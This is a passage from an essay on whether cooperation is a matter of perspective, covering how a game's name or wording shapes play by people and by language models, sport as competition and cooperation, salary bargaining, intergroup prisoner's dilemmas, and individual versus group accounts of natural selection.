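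Team reasoning and concern for the other player are harder to tell apart in the giving game, because both can lead to giving. One test is whether people still give after learning that the other player has withheld. Someone with a weight above 1/3 should, but a team reasoner may decide that there is no longer a team. The Noba Project reports experiments in which researchers encouraged some participants to empathise with a partner. Those participants were more likely to cooperate, even after learning that the partner had not, which looks like concern for the partner. In other experiments, people took less from a shared resource when researchers called them "group members" instead of "individuals". That fits team reasoning better, although the word "group" may also have made them care more about one another.

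Team reasoning, unlike a change in w, doesn't have to change what the players want. Hi-Lo is a common-interest game whether or not its players think as a team, but thinking as a team gives them a better reason to choose High.

### Changing only the name

A game's name alone might change how people play it, by changing how they understand it. An early experiment, cited in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, found more cooperation when researchers described a game as "international negotiations" than when they described it as "economic bargaining".

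Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, ran a better-known test with American college students and with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Participants played several rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same rules and payoffs, but the researchers called it the Community Game for some and the Wall Street Game for others. About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game.

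The researchers also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate. Their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. People may be bad at judging who will cooperate in an unfamiliar game, so this doesn't show that character is irrelevant. But it is a reason to be cautious about inferring someone's aims from how they behave under one description.

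A game's name could affect cooperation by making people want to cooperate or by making them expect others to. In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when only one player controlled their own move, or when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" made people more generous, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too. The researchers concluded that names help people coordinate by changing what they expect of each other.

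This conclusion also implies that at least some participants wanted more than money. Someone who wants only money should withhold in a single round, no matter what they expect the other player to do. Expectations matter to people who would like to cooperate if the other player does, as in the version of the giving game with guilt. For them, a friendly name can raise the expected chance of a gift from below 50 percent to above it, which makes giving the better move.

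Later experiments mostly support this explanation, though the game's name doesn't always shift behaviour in the same direction. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated dilemma in which one player moved before the other, and found higher contributions in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the players' beliefs. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, compared instructions about giving with instructions about taking. The wording changed both behaviour and beliefs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but had no effect in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do.

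*Investigating Dishonesty* cites an exception, an experiment in which describing a dictator game in terms of taxes changed how people divided the money, possibly because it reminded them of their political identity. *Accounting for Preferences and Beliefs in Social Framing Effects* found mixed effects of framing in public goods games, but people's social value orientation and their expectations each helped predict how much they contributed. So a game's name probably affects play mainly through players' beliefs, while their aims determine whether those beliefs make a difference.

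### Language models and the wording of a game

Language models learn from human writing, in which words like "cooperate" and "exploit" carry strong associations. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the story around a game affected models' choices even when the incentives stayed the same. More recent experiments have tried to identify which words or details matter.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, each instructed to maximise its own total payoff. When asked to answer with a single word, the three larger models cooperated in every round. They still cooperated at least 89 percent of the time after the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. But when the researchers replaced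 the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent.

Grim trigger can make it sensible to cooperate for 50 rounds of a repeated game, but it is a mistake to let the choice depend on the labels. The smallest model's choices also depended on the units of the payoffs. It cooperated about half the time in an unnamed version of the game, but always cooperated after the researchers doubled every payoff and added 1, which doesn't change the game strategically.

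The researchers then measured which answer the smallest model would favour if it stopped at each of its 32 layers. It leaned toward defection for the first three-quarters of the layers, and the probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 before dropping to 0.39 at the end. With the labels "Circle" and "Square", this late rise did not occur. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models fail to play the equilibrium because they react to the words, not because they lack competence. But their own results cast doubt on the models' competence. In 48 random games with neutral labels, the best model played close to an equilibrium only 42 percent of the time, and another never did.

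Moral wording has had less consistent effects on newer models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had pairs of identical models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 30 times for each version of the instructions. One version used the standard labels for the moves, and another called them "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". The table compares the effect of this change with that of rewriting the player's description from a paragraph into a list. According to an earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the paragraph and the list had the same meaning, which was that the player was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff.

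| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | Moral wording | List instead of paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | +19.3 | −75.2 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | +0.8 (not significant) | −77.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | −9.0 (not significant) | −35.7 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | +2.2 | −1.3 |

For three of the four models, the layout mattered far more than the moral language. Presenting the same facts as a list reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98 to 23 percent, although a list doesn't make the game look more competitive. So when a model's behaviour changes with the wording, such as when the instructions mention fairness, the change may have little to do with whether the model sees the game as cooperative or competitive.

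In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model write stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma about allies, enemies and neutral parties, then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 to choose between two options in each story. GPT-4o cooperated 72 percent of the time with allies, 61 percent with neutral parties and 44 percent with enemies. But the stories didn't state the payoffs. A reader might reasonably assume that betraying an ally has worse consequences than betraying an enemy, so the models may have been responding to different games, not just different descriptions of one game.

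Adding explicit payoffs to stories reduces this ambiguity and also changes how models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) did this with realistic scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Across 14 models, equilibrium choices rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and choices that maximised total welfare fell by 10.6. When the researchers presented 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as payoffs alone, the vast majority of models chose the equilibrium.

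Some changes of wording have very little effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote a public goods game as a community project, with "community members" making "investments". Llama 3.3 still contributed a lot, while OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to free-ride. By contrast, *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reports that cooperation was, on average, 31 percentage points higher when the story was about sharing with a friend than when it was about business. This figure comes from cooperation rates reconstructed from earlier publications, so it does not independently confirm their results.

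Telling a model what to want is different from renaming its moves. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) had models play trust games as either a selfish or an unselfish character. The character affected the models' responses more than the choice of model or game did. An instruction to be unselfish is roughly an instruction to use a higher w, so a model that follows it should play differently. So should a learning agent whose designer builds a higher w into its rewards.

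Information about the other player can also matter. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) showed models a score for how similar they were to the other agent, and found that this can induce cooperation. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability s that the other agent will make the same choice. It then expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from defecting, so cooperating looks better when s is above 3/4. Many decision theorists would object that the model's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting still gives it 1 more whatever the other agent has chosen. Both sides accept the same payoffs but disagree about how a player should reason from them.

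### Does disagreement mean there is no fact?

Players' aims determine their payoffs, so two pairs who play the giving game with different aims are playing different games. If the players in one pair want to get ahead of each other, their game is zero-sum, and if those in another pair want the largest total, theirs is common-interest. The labels therefore describe more than how people see the game, even though one person may see a contest and another a joint project. Anyone who knows what the players want can work out which game they are playing, even without sharing their aims. The same is true when aims are temporary, as they may be for friends who try hard to beat each other at chess for an evening.

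People can also be wrong about the game they are in. The two diners who prefer different restaurants still want to eat together, even if each treats the evening as pure conflict. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* found that GPT-4 tended to mistake every game it played for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including games that were not, because cooperating was the better move even for a selfish player.

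To test this reply, we need to measure people's aims separately from the giving game. Otherwise, whenever someone gives, we can say that they must have cared enough about the other player, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Someone who chooses option C in the orientation task has a weight between −1/4 and 1/4, and should withhold in the giving game. If many such people gave, we would have to look for another explanation, such as guilt, team reasoning or a misunderstanding of the rules.

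A harder problem arises when people's aims depend on how the game is described. If giving the game a friendly name changes only what players expect, their aims stay the same and so does the game. If the name also makes them care more about each other, the game is definite once they have heard the name, but there may be no single game they were playing all along.

GPT-5.2's response to a list may be a case with no definite effective game. The payoffs in its instructions form a Prisoner's Dilemma in either layout, but its choices under the two layouts don't reveal a consistent weight on the other player's payoff or any other stable aim. We can say which game the researchers set and how the model played it, but we may not be able to tell which effective game, if any, it was playing.

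## Competing by agreement, and where the game's boundary is drawn

Two friends who meet for an evening of chess want to spend time together, and each tries to win. An observer who counts only the moves on the board will call this a competition, while one who also counts the choice to accept or decline the invitation will find that both friends got something they wanted. This is a difference of frame, the fourth of the five senses of "perspective". The observers disagree about which options and outcomes belong to the game, though they may agree completely about what each friend wants.

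### Obstacles taken up on purpose

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport*, 2020). A marathon runner who only wanted to be at the finish line would take a taxi, and a chess player who only wanted the other king could grab it while the opponent was looking away. Players accept rules against these easy methods because without the rules there would be no race and no chess. They reverse the ordinary practice of choosing means to reach an end they value, because they choose the end, often an arbitrary one, for the sake of the activity of pursuing it.

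Nguyen's *Competition as Cooperation* applies this to opponents. A climber who decides to reach the summit using only hands and feet turns a rock wall into a satisfying obstacle, and basketball turns other players into satisfying obstacles. A defender who blocks my shot provides the difficulty I wanted. But this only partly shows that competition is cooperation, because Suits's definition also covers people who accept the rules in order to win, and they lose something they really want whenever the other side wins.

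Nguyen therefore picks out a narrower kind of play, called striving play, in which people take on the obstacles because they value the struggle itself. They still try to win, since otherwise there would be no struggle, but winning is a disposable end that they adopt for a time and then drop. The friends at the chessboard have two sets of payoffs, one that they act on during the game and one that they use to judge the evening afterwards. A good move by one friend makes it harder for the other to win, but it also provides the struggle that the other values.

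Players need the right attitude, but the game must also suit them. Nguyen imagines a contest in which two people insult each other until one cries, which is competitive but gives neither of them a struggle worth having. The board game Diplomacy delights some people and makes others miserable, because they can't bear to have friends lie to their faces. A chess player who is far stronger than the opponent will crush them. Keeping a good match may mean passing up a chance to improve. Nguyen describes a husband who is as good at racquetball as his spouse and turns down free lessons from a professional so that their games stay close.

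A game can be good for everyone even if some players don't have good intentions. Nguyen says that more than once, he has rescued an evening from an aggressive guest by bringing out a board game. The guest tried to destroy everyone else, and the others had a good time because the rules turned his attacks into interesting problems for them to solve.

### Consent, excellence and the wish to win

Steven Weimer bases his account mainly on consent. As Nguyen describes Weimer's view, players who agree to a match take on a duty to play by its rules, so a player who blocks a shot is keeping a promise. Consent also takes priority over other values. If baseball players have agreed to forbid violent retaliation, they must not retaliate, even if retaliation would promote athletic excellence.

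In Nguyen's counterexample, an expert martial artist seeks out cocky beginners, gets their consent, and humiliates them. The expert keeps to the rules, but the beginners gain nothing. This shows that consent doesn't guarantee a shared benefit. The example is weaker evidence against the claim that consent settles what players may do to one another, and Nguyen grants that consent is probably the right test for physical harm. Agreeing to play is good evidence that someone expects to gain from the game, but they can be mistaken, as the beginners were.

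Robert Simon finds the shared benefit in excellence. Torres and Hager (2007), in *De-emphasizing Competition in Organized Youth Sport*, quote his description of sport as "a mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge". Opponents cooperate by giving each other the best challenge they can, and a loser can display excellence too. Torres and Hager call this the mutualist view and contrast it with the zero-sum view that the whole purpose of a contest is to separate winners from losers. They argue that both views give youth leagues a reason to keep score. Without a score, a league can't establish who won, and the children lose an important sign of how well they met the challenge.

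Nguyen objects that people don't play as Simon's view implies. A basketball player who wanted above all to show excellence would pass up an easy shot for a harder, more impressive one. Two athletes who wanted above all to develop each other's abilities would take turns setting up situations of the right difficulty, as people do in training. Simon could reply that taking the easy shot shows excellence at competing, but he would still need to explain why a match is so unlike a training session.

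Scott Kretchmar criticizes Simon on different grounds, arguing that athletes want to win. Nguyen reports three of his arguments. The first is that competitors want to have won, and to keep the victory as a possession, rather than just to strive. The second is that talk of a shared quest sounds like something losers make up afterwards. The third is that a beaten athlete can find redemption in the next match only if winning really matters. Nguyen replies to the third argument that a disposable end can last for several seasons. For example, someone may take up the aim of winning an amateur soccer league because they enjoy the drama of losing and coming back. Nguyen concedes that a contest between people who want to possess the victory will be zero-sum, but denies that their way of playing is better than the strivers'.

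*What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning* (Morgan, 2026) gives some support to Kretchmar's side. Morgan rejects the view of some philosophers that sports fans only pretend winning matters, and argues that a win is valuable in itself because the rules make it a difficult achievement. Giving an opponent a good game is also an achievement, but a lesser one.

If Morgan is right, players can care about victory and still both gain from a match. Suppose a good match is worth 3 to the winner and 1 to the loser, and staying at home is worth 0. The total is 4 whoever wins, so the match is zero-sum in the game theorist's sense, and each player has reason to try to win the extra 2. But even the loser does better than by staying at home. Philosophers of sport often use "zero-sum" to mean that only the winner benefits, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Simon's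 use of it. This match is zero-sum only in the first sense, so Kretchmar can be right about the match itself and Simon about the choice between playing and staying at home.

*The compatibility of zero-sum logic and mutualism in sport* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion, that athletes can wholeheartedly pursue both a clear-cut victory and shared benefits. Paul Gaffney goes further, arguing that the shared benefits depend on the contest. Morgan reports in *Competition and Fair Play* that Gaffney studied the "moral victories" of losers who play especially well, and concluded that these make sense only where a real victory is possible. Moral victories also suggest that real ones will follow, so they can't satisfy an athlete for long.

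### Enemies within limits

Hemmingsen (2020), in *Carl Schmitt, sportspersonship, and the Ius Publicum Ludis*, presents Nguyen with a dilemma. If the structure of a game turns competition into cooperation, it does so whatever the players are like, so unsporting conduct is impossible. If the change instead depends on players choosing to value striving, they would do better to set up ideal situations for each other than to try to win. Nguyen made this same objection to Simon.

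Nguyen has an answer to the first half of this, since a structure can be necessary without being sufficient. The other half is harder to answer, because a player who values a close struggle and is winning easily has a reason to ease off. Nguyen's solution is for players to cooperate beforehand by choosing a suitable game and opponent, so that they can then forget about each other's enjoyment and play to win. This doesn't help when players discover a mismatch halfway through. If a boxer realizes that he is pummelling a friend, Nguyen recommends calling off the match and finding another game.

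Hemmingsen's own view requires much less cooperation. The German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished an enemy, whom one wants to defeat, from a foe, whom one hates and wants to destroy. Hemmingsen thinks opponents in sport are enemies in this sense. They don't aim at each other's good, but they accept limits on what they may do to win, and so treat each other as equals. Someone who cheats, refuses to shake hands or doesn't try fails to treat the opponent as an equal.

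His main example comes from the 2011 World Fencing Championships. The Tunisian federation had instructed Sarra Besbes not to fight the Israeli Noam Mills, so Besbes stood on the platform and let Mills score five touches. Mills won and burst into tears. The philosopher Heather Reid, who like Simon ties the value of sport to excellence, thinks the victory lacked meaning for Mills because it didn't show that she was the better athlete. Hemmingsen finds that implausible, because the win improved Mills's chances of showing her excellence in later rounds. He suggests that she wept because Besbes had refused to recognise her as an equal. We can't tell from one person's tears which explanation is right, and both may be true. But the example counts against the idea that an athlete wants only a win from an opponent.

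### A fixed sum inside a deal

Bargaining raises the same problem without any play or sportsmanship. In *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto*, Manheim argues that whether an interaction is zero-sum depends on context. Manheim's example is a salary negotiation, where every extra dollar for the worker costs the employer a dollar, yet both would prefer a deal to no deal. Manheim concludes that the negotiation is cooperative even though it is zero-sum.

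Suppose a worker would accept any wage of at least 50, and the employer would pay up to 80.

| | Worker's gain | Employer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wage of 60** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Wage of 70** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **No deal** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every wage between 50 and 80 gives a total of 30, so once the two are certain to deal, the choice of wage is pure conflict, or zero-sum (as long as both value each extra dollar equally). But both prefer either wage in the table to no deal, so the whole negotiation is a mixed-motive game.

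An observer can't choose the frame freely, because the right one depends on whether either side can walk away. If the law required an arbitrator to set a wage between 50 and 80, and neither side could leave, choosing the wage would be the whole game. In an ordinary negotiation either side can leave, and a worker who forgets this will bargain badly. Suppose the employer is certain to accept 65 but has only an even chance of accepting 75, and will end the talks otherwise. Asking for 65 gains the worker 15, while asking for 75 gains 25 half the time, or 12.5 on average. The higher demand is worth making only if the employer is more than 60 percent likely to accept it. At even odds, it also halves the two sides' expected total gain from 30 to 15, which can't happen in a zero-sum game.

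Manheim also lists ways for the two sides to enlarge the total, such as flexible hours, which may be worth more to the worker than they cost the employer. If they cost 2 and are worth 8, a deal that includes them has a total of 36, so even two people who are certain to reach a deal have something to gain together. This differs from including the chance to walk away, which corrects the description of the game because that chance was there all along. If the employer couldn't offer flexible hours until someone devised a new rota, the rota changes the game itself.

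Another of Manheim's examples concerns payoffs more than frames. When a family divides a cake, the amount of cake is fixed, but the children want icing and Manheim wants chocolate cake, so everyone can get more of what they like. The estate that the two heirs disputed was similar, because the property was fixed but its value to them was not.

Whether a constant matters also depends on the frame, because adding or subtracting one from every payoff is harmless only if nobody can refuse the game. Manheim compares the accomplices in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, who will go to prison whatever they do, with contestants on the television show *Golden Balls*, who choose whether to split or steal a jackpot and may go home rich. Manheim treats these as the same game at different levels of payoff, though they aren't quite the same, because a contestant whose rival steals gets nothing either way.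 Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the giving game likewise gives no player a reason to move differently. Both still withhold, and each ends up with −5. But if they could have stayed out for 0, neither would have agreed to play.

### When the inner contest stays a contest

Like the wage negotiation, the chess evening is a contest inside an agreement. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each friend also gets 1/2 from an evening of chess whatever the result, and not playing is worth 0. The two payoffs then add up to 1 in every finished game, so any move that helps White hurts Black by the same amount. But both friends still gain by agreeing to play, since if they are equally strong, each can expect 1/2 instead of 0.

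This gives a second reason for wanting a well-matched opponent, and it applies even to people who care a lot about winning. Leaving draws aside, a player who wins with probability p has an expected payoff of 1/2 + p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1/2, which is positive only when p is above 1/4. So both friends will want to play only if each wins more than one game in four.

Now suppose the benefit depends on the moves. White can win at once or begin a longer attack that wins nine times in ten and otherwise loses. Before adding either friend's enjoyment, the longer attack is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to White and −0.8 to Black. The table lists White's payoff first.

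| | White wins at once | White plays the longer attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Each friend enjoys any game (1/2)** | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.3, −0.3 |
| **Each friend enjoys only a long game (1/2)** | 1, −1 | 1.3, −0.3 |

In the upper row, White prefers to win at once and Black would rather White didn't, as in any pure conflict. In the lower row, both prefer the longer attack, so White has a reason to pass up a certain win, and the two could benefit from agreeing on this in advance. They are still opponents, but in a mixed-motive game.

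If one player gets r from a contest, the other gets −r, and both receive a further benefit s, their payoffs are r + s and −r + s, which add up to 2s. When s is the same however the contest goes, this total is constant and the contest is still pure conflict. When s varies, there will usually be some outcomes that both players prefer to others. The exception is a benefit that rises and falls in step with the result. For example, two friends might both be slightly happier if the younger one won. They remain in pure conflict as long as each still prefers to win and the game can't end in a draw, because the benefit only changes how much each has at stake. Developers also use contests for a wider purpose when they train a program by having it play against itself, or set two AI systems to debate before a judge. Apart from cases like that of the two friends, these contests too remain pure conflict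 only if the benefit the players share doesn't depend on how the contest goes.

Striving play doesn't meet this condition on its own, because a close game is a better struggle than a rout. Nguyen's players instead keep the contest pure by acting only on their temporary payoffs and ignoring the shared benefit until the game is over. Hemmingsen's shared benefit comes closer to meeting the condition, because the respect opponents show each other by trying hard within limits is the same whoever wins.

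The condition also helps to explain why good design matters so much to Nguyen. Suppose I enjoy facing your strong moves. My enjoyment depends on your choices and not on mine, so adding it to my payoff gives me no reason to move differently. It gives you no reason to play strong moves either, unless you care about my enjoyment. You play them because they help you win. In the insult contest, the winning moves are the ones that hurt most, but in a well-designed game they also give the opponent a good struggle, so neither player has to think about the other's enjoyment.

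### What a wider frame can bring in

In *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, MacRae (2023) agrees with the philosopher Joseph Heath that sports are win-lose contests by design. Most moral rules exist to stop people from exploiting one another, but sports deliberately set players against each other because a hard contest produces excellence and drama for spectators to enjoy. Heath gives the example of a football kicker about to attempt a winning field goal, who would be wrong to stop and wonder how he would feel in his opponents' place.

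Spectators' enjoyment varies a great deal with how a match goes, but it doesn't change the contest unless it affects the players' payoffs, which it can do through ticket sales. Suppose two clubs are playing a best-of-seven series and share the ticket sales from every match. The club that is ahead has a reason to lose a match, because a longer series sells more tickets, and its rival would also benefit. The series is then no longer a pure conflict between the clubs, although a spectator who knows only the rules of the sport would see no difference.

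Looking beyond the contest itself can also reveal a shared loss. Heath points out that athletes have an incentive to train harder than their rivals, who then train harder too. Suppose two equal athletes compete for a win worth 1, with a loss worth −1, and the time and exhaustion of extra training take 1/4 off an athlete's total. If only one of them does the extra training, that athlete wins three times in four, which raises their average result from 0 to 1/2 before subtracting the 1/4.

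| | Athlete 2 trains more | Athlete 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete 1 trains more** | −1/4, −1/4 | 1/4, −1/2 |
| **Athlete 1 does not** | −1/2, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Two athletes preparing for a match each do better by training more, whatever the other does, and when both train more, both end up worse off than if neither had done so. The match alone is zero-sum, but if the game includes the months of training before it, the athletes are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Spectators see better sport when both train more, so they have a reason to hope the athletes don't agree to train less.

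MacRae adds that this pressure tempts athletes to seek the rewards of winning without the effort. In 1980 Rosie Ruiz joined the Boston Marathon less than a mile from the finish, ahead of the real leaders, and held the title for about a week. The rules forbade this, and the other runners had trained and paced themselves assuming that everyone would start at the beginning. But an agreement removes an option from a game only if the players keep to it, so the runners were wrong about which game they were playing.

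## Cooperation inside a group as competition between groups

If two athletes agreed to train less, both would be better off, but spectators would see worse sport. Whether the agreement looks like cooperation depends partly on whose gains and losses we count. That choice is the level, the last of the five senses of "perspective". Much of the case for calling cooperation a matter of perspective depends on the level, because an act can help one group while harming a larger one.

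### One token counted three ways

Suppose six people form two groups of three, and each has a token worth 2 if they keep it. Giving up a token adds 1 to the payoff of each member of the giver's group, including the giver, and subtracts 1 from the payoff of each member of the other group. The giver has a net loss of 1, but the other two members gain 1 each, so the group gains 1. The other group loses a total of 3, so all six people together lose 2.

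Giving looks like a sacrifice if we count only the giver's payoff, and like cooperation if we count the group's. If we count all six players, the group gains 1 at the expense of its neighbours, who lose 3.

Inside each group, the members face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by keeping the token, but each gets 1 more if all three give than if all three keep. Now suppose each group acts as a single player. The table shows the payoff to each member of Group A, then the payoff to each member of Group B.

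| | Group B keeps | Group B gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A keeps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Group A gives** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the giving game, with keeping the tokens in place of giving. Giving up a token is the cooperative move in the dilemma inside the group, but when every member does it, the group makes the uncooperative move in the dilemma between the groups. Everyone ends with 0 if all six people give up their tokens and with 2 if all six keep them, so they do better here by being selfish than by being loyal to their groups.

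The psychologist Gary Bornstein built a research programme on such cases. In *Intergroup conflict*, he points out that conflicts between groups generally involve conflicts of interest within the groups too, and he classifies the "team games" that contain both kinds of conflict.

### Helping one's own group and harming the other

Bornstein introduced a game like the one with tokens in 1992, under the name Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma. Weisel and Zultan, in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, use a version in which each of three group members starts with 140 units of money. Contributing costs 50 and pays 30 to every member of the group, including the contributor, who loses 20 overall. The ordinary, single-group dilemma has only these payoffs, while in the intergroup dilemma every contribution also takes 30 from each of the three members of another group.

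In 1994, Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found that people cooperated roughly twice as often in the intergroup dilemma as in the single-group game. Selfishness can't explain the difference, because a contributor loses the same amount in both games. Concern for everyone's welfare would predict more cooperation in the single-group game. With Weisel and Zultan's payoffs, for example, a contribution raises the total payoff by 40 in the single-group game but lowers it by 50 in the intergroup game.

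*Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that the two games are strategically equivalent. The other group's contributions reduce a player's payoff by the same amount whatever that player does, so they belong to the nonstrategic part of the game. The three versions of the giving game showed that this part affects welfare, and Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's result shows that it can also affect what people do, at least at first. When Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play both games for 40 rounds, cooperation started higher in the intergroup game, then fell until the difference disappeared. The players may have gradually learned what their own moves earned them.

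The effect also extends beyond one-off choices in a laboratory. *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) reviews an experiment in a real-life setting, where competition between groups increased cooperation within them even though people held unequal positions and chose how much to contribute over a continuing interaction. Bornstein and Erev found in another experiment that at least part of the increase came from motivation rather than from the structure of the payoffs.

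An intergroup conflict exposes my group to harm and also lets me harm the other group. Weisel and Zultan separated these effects with an asymmetric game in which contributions by one group, the attackers, hurt the other group, the victims, but the victims' contributions affected only the victims. In an experiment with 444 participants in Jena, Germany, behaviour depended on whether the other group could harm the participants' own group, not on whether participants could harm the other group.

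The description of the threat also affected how much people contributed. One set of instructions showed payoffs as depending on the difference between the two groups' contributions, while another explained what each contribution did to each person. People contributed when they saw a threat to their group, but withheld when they saw the same threat as aimed at them personally. Only the description had changed, as with the Community Game and the Wall Street Game. So conflict between groups doesn't automatically increase contributions, and part of the increase comes from people thinking of their group as a unit.

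This doesn't show that contributors want to hurt anyone, because in Bornstein's game they can't help their own group without hurting the other group. In 2008, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv introduced a game in which contributors choose between two pools. Both pools help the contributor's own group equally, but only one harms the other group. The table shows the effects of one token.

| | Giver | Other two members | Three outsiders | All six |
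|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful pool** | −1 | +2 | −3 | −2 |
| **Harmless pool** | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

A player who chooses the harmful pool over the harmless one gains nothing for themselves or their group, so the choice suggests that they want the outsiders to be worse off. Weisel and Zultan report that people in several experiments put much less into the harmful pool than into the harmless one.

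The same aims can explain both results if people care a little about outsiders but more about their own group. Suppose a player values the other members' payoffs as much as their own, and outsiders' payoffs a fifth as much. Giving to the harmful pool is then worth −1 + 2 − 3/5 = 0.4, so the player gives to it if it is the only pool. Giving to the harmless pool is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the player switches to that pool when it is available.

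Weisel and Zultan point out that studies that found more cooperation under conflict had described the payoffs as a comparison between groups, while the two-pool studies had described the harm to individuals. Some of the apparent reluctance to harm outsiders may come from this difference in wording. Wording could also influence a team reasoner, whose answer to "What should we do?" depends on who "we" are. In an earlier experiment by Kramer and Brewer, people facing a dilemma over a shared resource cooperated more when the researchers stressed an identity that everyone shared than when they stressed one that divided the participants.

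### Selection within and among groups

Biologists have argued about levels for longer, with payoffs measured in offspring instead of money. They ask how a trait can spread if it helps others but leaves its bearer with fewer offspring. One answer is group selection, in which altruists do worse than their selfish neighbours, but groups with more altruists produce more offspring. In a rival answer, biologists count only each individual's offspring and treat the group as part of that individual's surroundings.

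The biologist Benjamin Kerr and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith showed that these can be two ways of recording the same facts. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, consider a population that forms groups of n, reproduces, and then mixes again. For a group with i altruists, the individual account needs two numbers: α, the offspring of each altruist, and β, the offspring of each selfish member. The group account also needs two: π, the offspring of the whole group, and φ, the altruists' share of them. Either pair yields the other:

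π = iα + (n − i)β and φ = iα/π

α = φπ/i and β = (1 − φ)π/(n − i)

The giving game makes this concrete. Suppose organisms pair up, play it once, and each have two offspring plus their payoff.

| | Offspring of each giver (α) | Offspring of each withholder (β) | Pair's total (π) | Givers' share (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two givers** | 4 | none present | 8 | 1 |
| **One of each** | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1/6 |
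| **Two withholders** | none present | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose half the population are givers and individuals tend to pair with their own type, so that 3/8 of pairs contain two givers, 3/8 contain none, and 1/4 are mixed. In the individual account, three-quarters of givers are paired with another giver, so givers average 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 3.25 offspring. Withholders average 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.75. Givers therefore rise from 50 percent of the population to about 54 percent.

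In the group account, the givers' share drops from 1/2 to 1/6 within every mixed pair. But pairs of givers produce twice as many offspring as pairs of withholders, which more than offsets this loss, so the givers' overall share is again 54 percent. With purely random pairing, it falls to about 42 percent in both accounts.

Giving spreads if organisms are paired with their own type often enough. Suppose each organism gets a partner of its own type with probability r and otherwise draws a partner at random. A giver loses 1, but its probability of receiving 3 is higher than a withholder's by r, so giving spreads when 3r is greater than 1, which means r must be above 1/3. The same threshold applied to concern for the other player and to patience in the repeated game, because in each case a benefit of 3 has to justify a loss of 1.

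Although the two accounts are equivalent, each makes some facts easier to see. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith discuss a parasite that must travel from an ant to a cow or sheep. One of the worms in the ant forms a cyst in its brain, which makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The worm in the brain dies, and the rest benefit. If the count starts in the ant, a lone worm with this trait leaves no offspring. But the worms multiply earlier, inside a snail, and travel on together. In a simplified model that starts the count in the snail, a lone carrier of the trait leaves 1 surviving offspring on average, because a copy of it shares the ant, compared with 0.2 for a worm in a snail without any carriers. The worms' lives are the same in both descriptions, but starting in the snail makes it easier to see how the trait can spread.

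Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend moving back and forth between the accounts, a position they call "gestalt-switching pluralism" after pictures that can be seen in two ways. The accounts are interchangeable only because they agree on every fact, so their interchangeability does not show that cooperation is a matter of perspective. In both accounts, givers do worse than their partners in mixed pairs, pairs with more givers produce more, and giving spreads under the same conditions.

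Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to define altruism. In another of their examples, two cyclists ride a tandem and split a $20 prize if they win. Each can spend $1 on special shoes that raise the pair's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If only one rider buys the shoes, the buyer expects to gain $4 and the partner $5. If neither does, both expect nothing. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson define altruism as behaviour that helps the group but leaves the individual worse off than the rest of it, so buying the shoes counts. Other biologists require a net loss to the individual, so for them it doesn't count, because the buyer expects to be $4 better off. Either definition is compatible with both accounts, and neither changes the prediction that buyers will spread.

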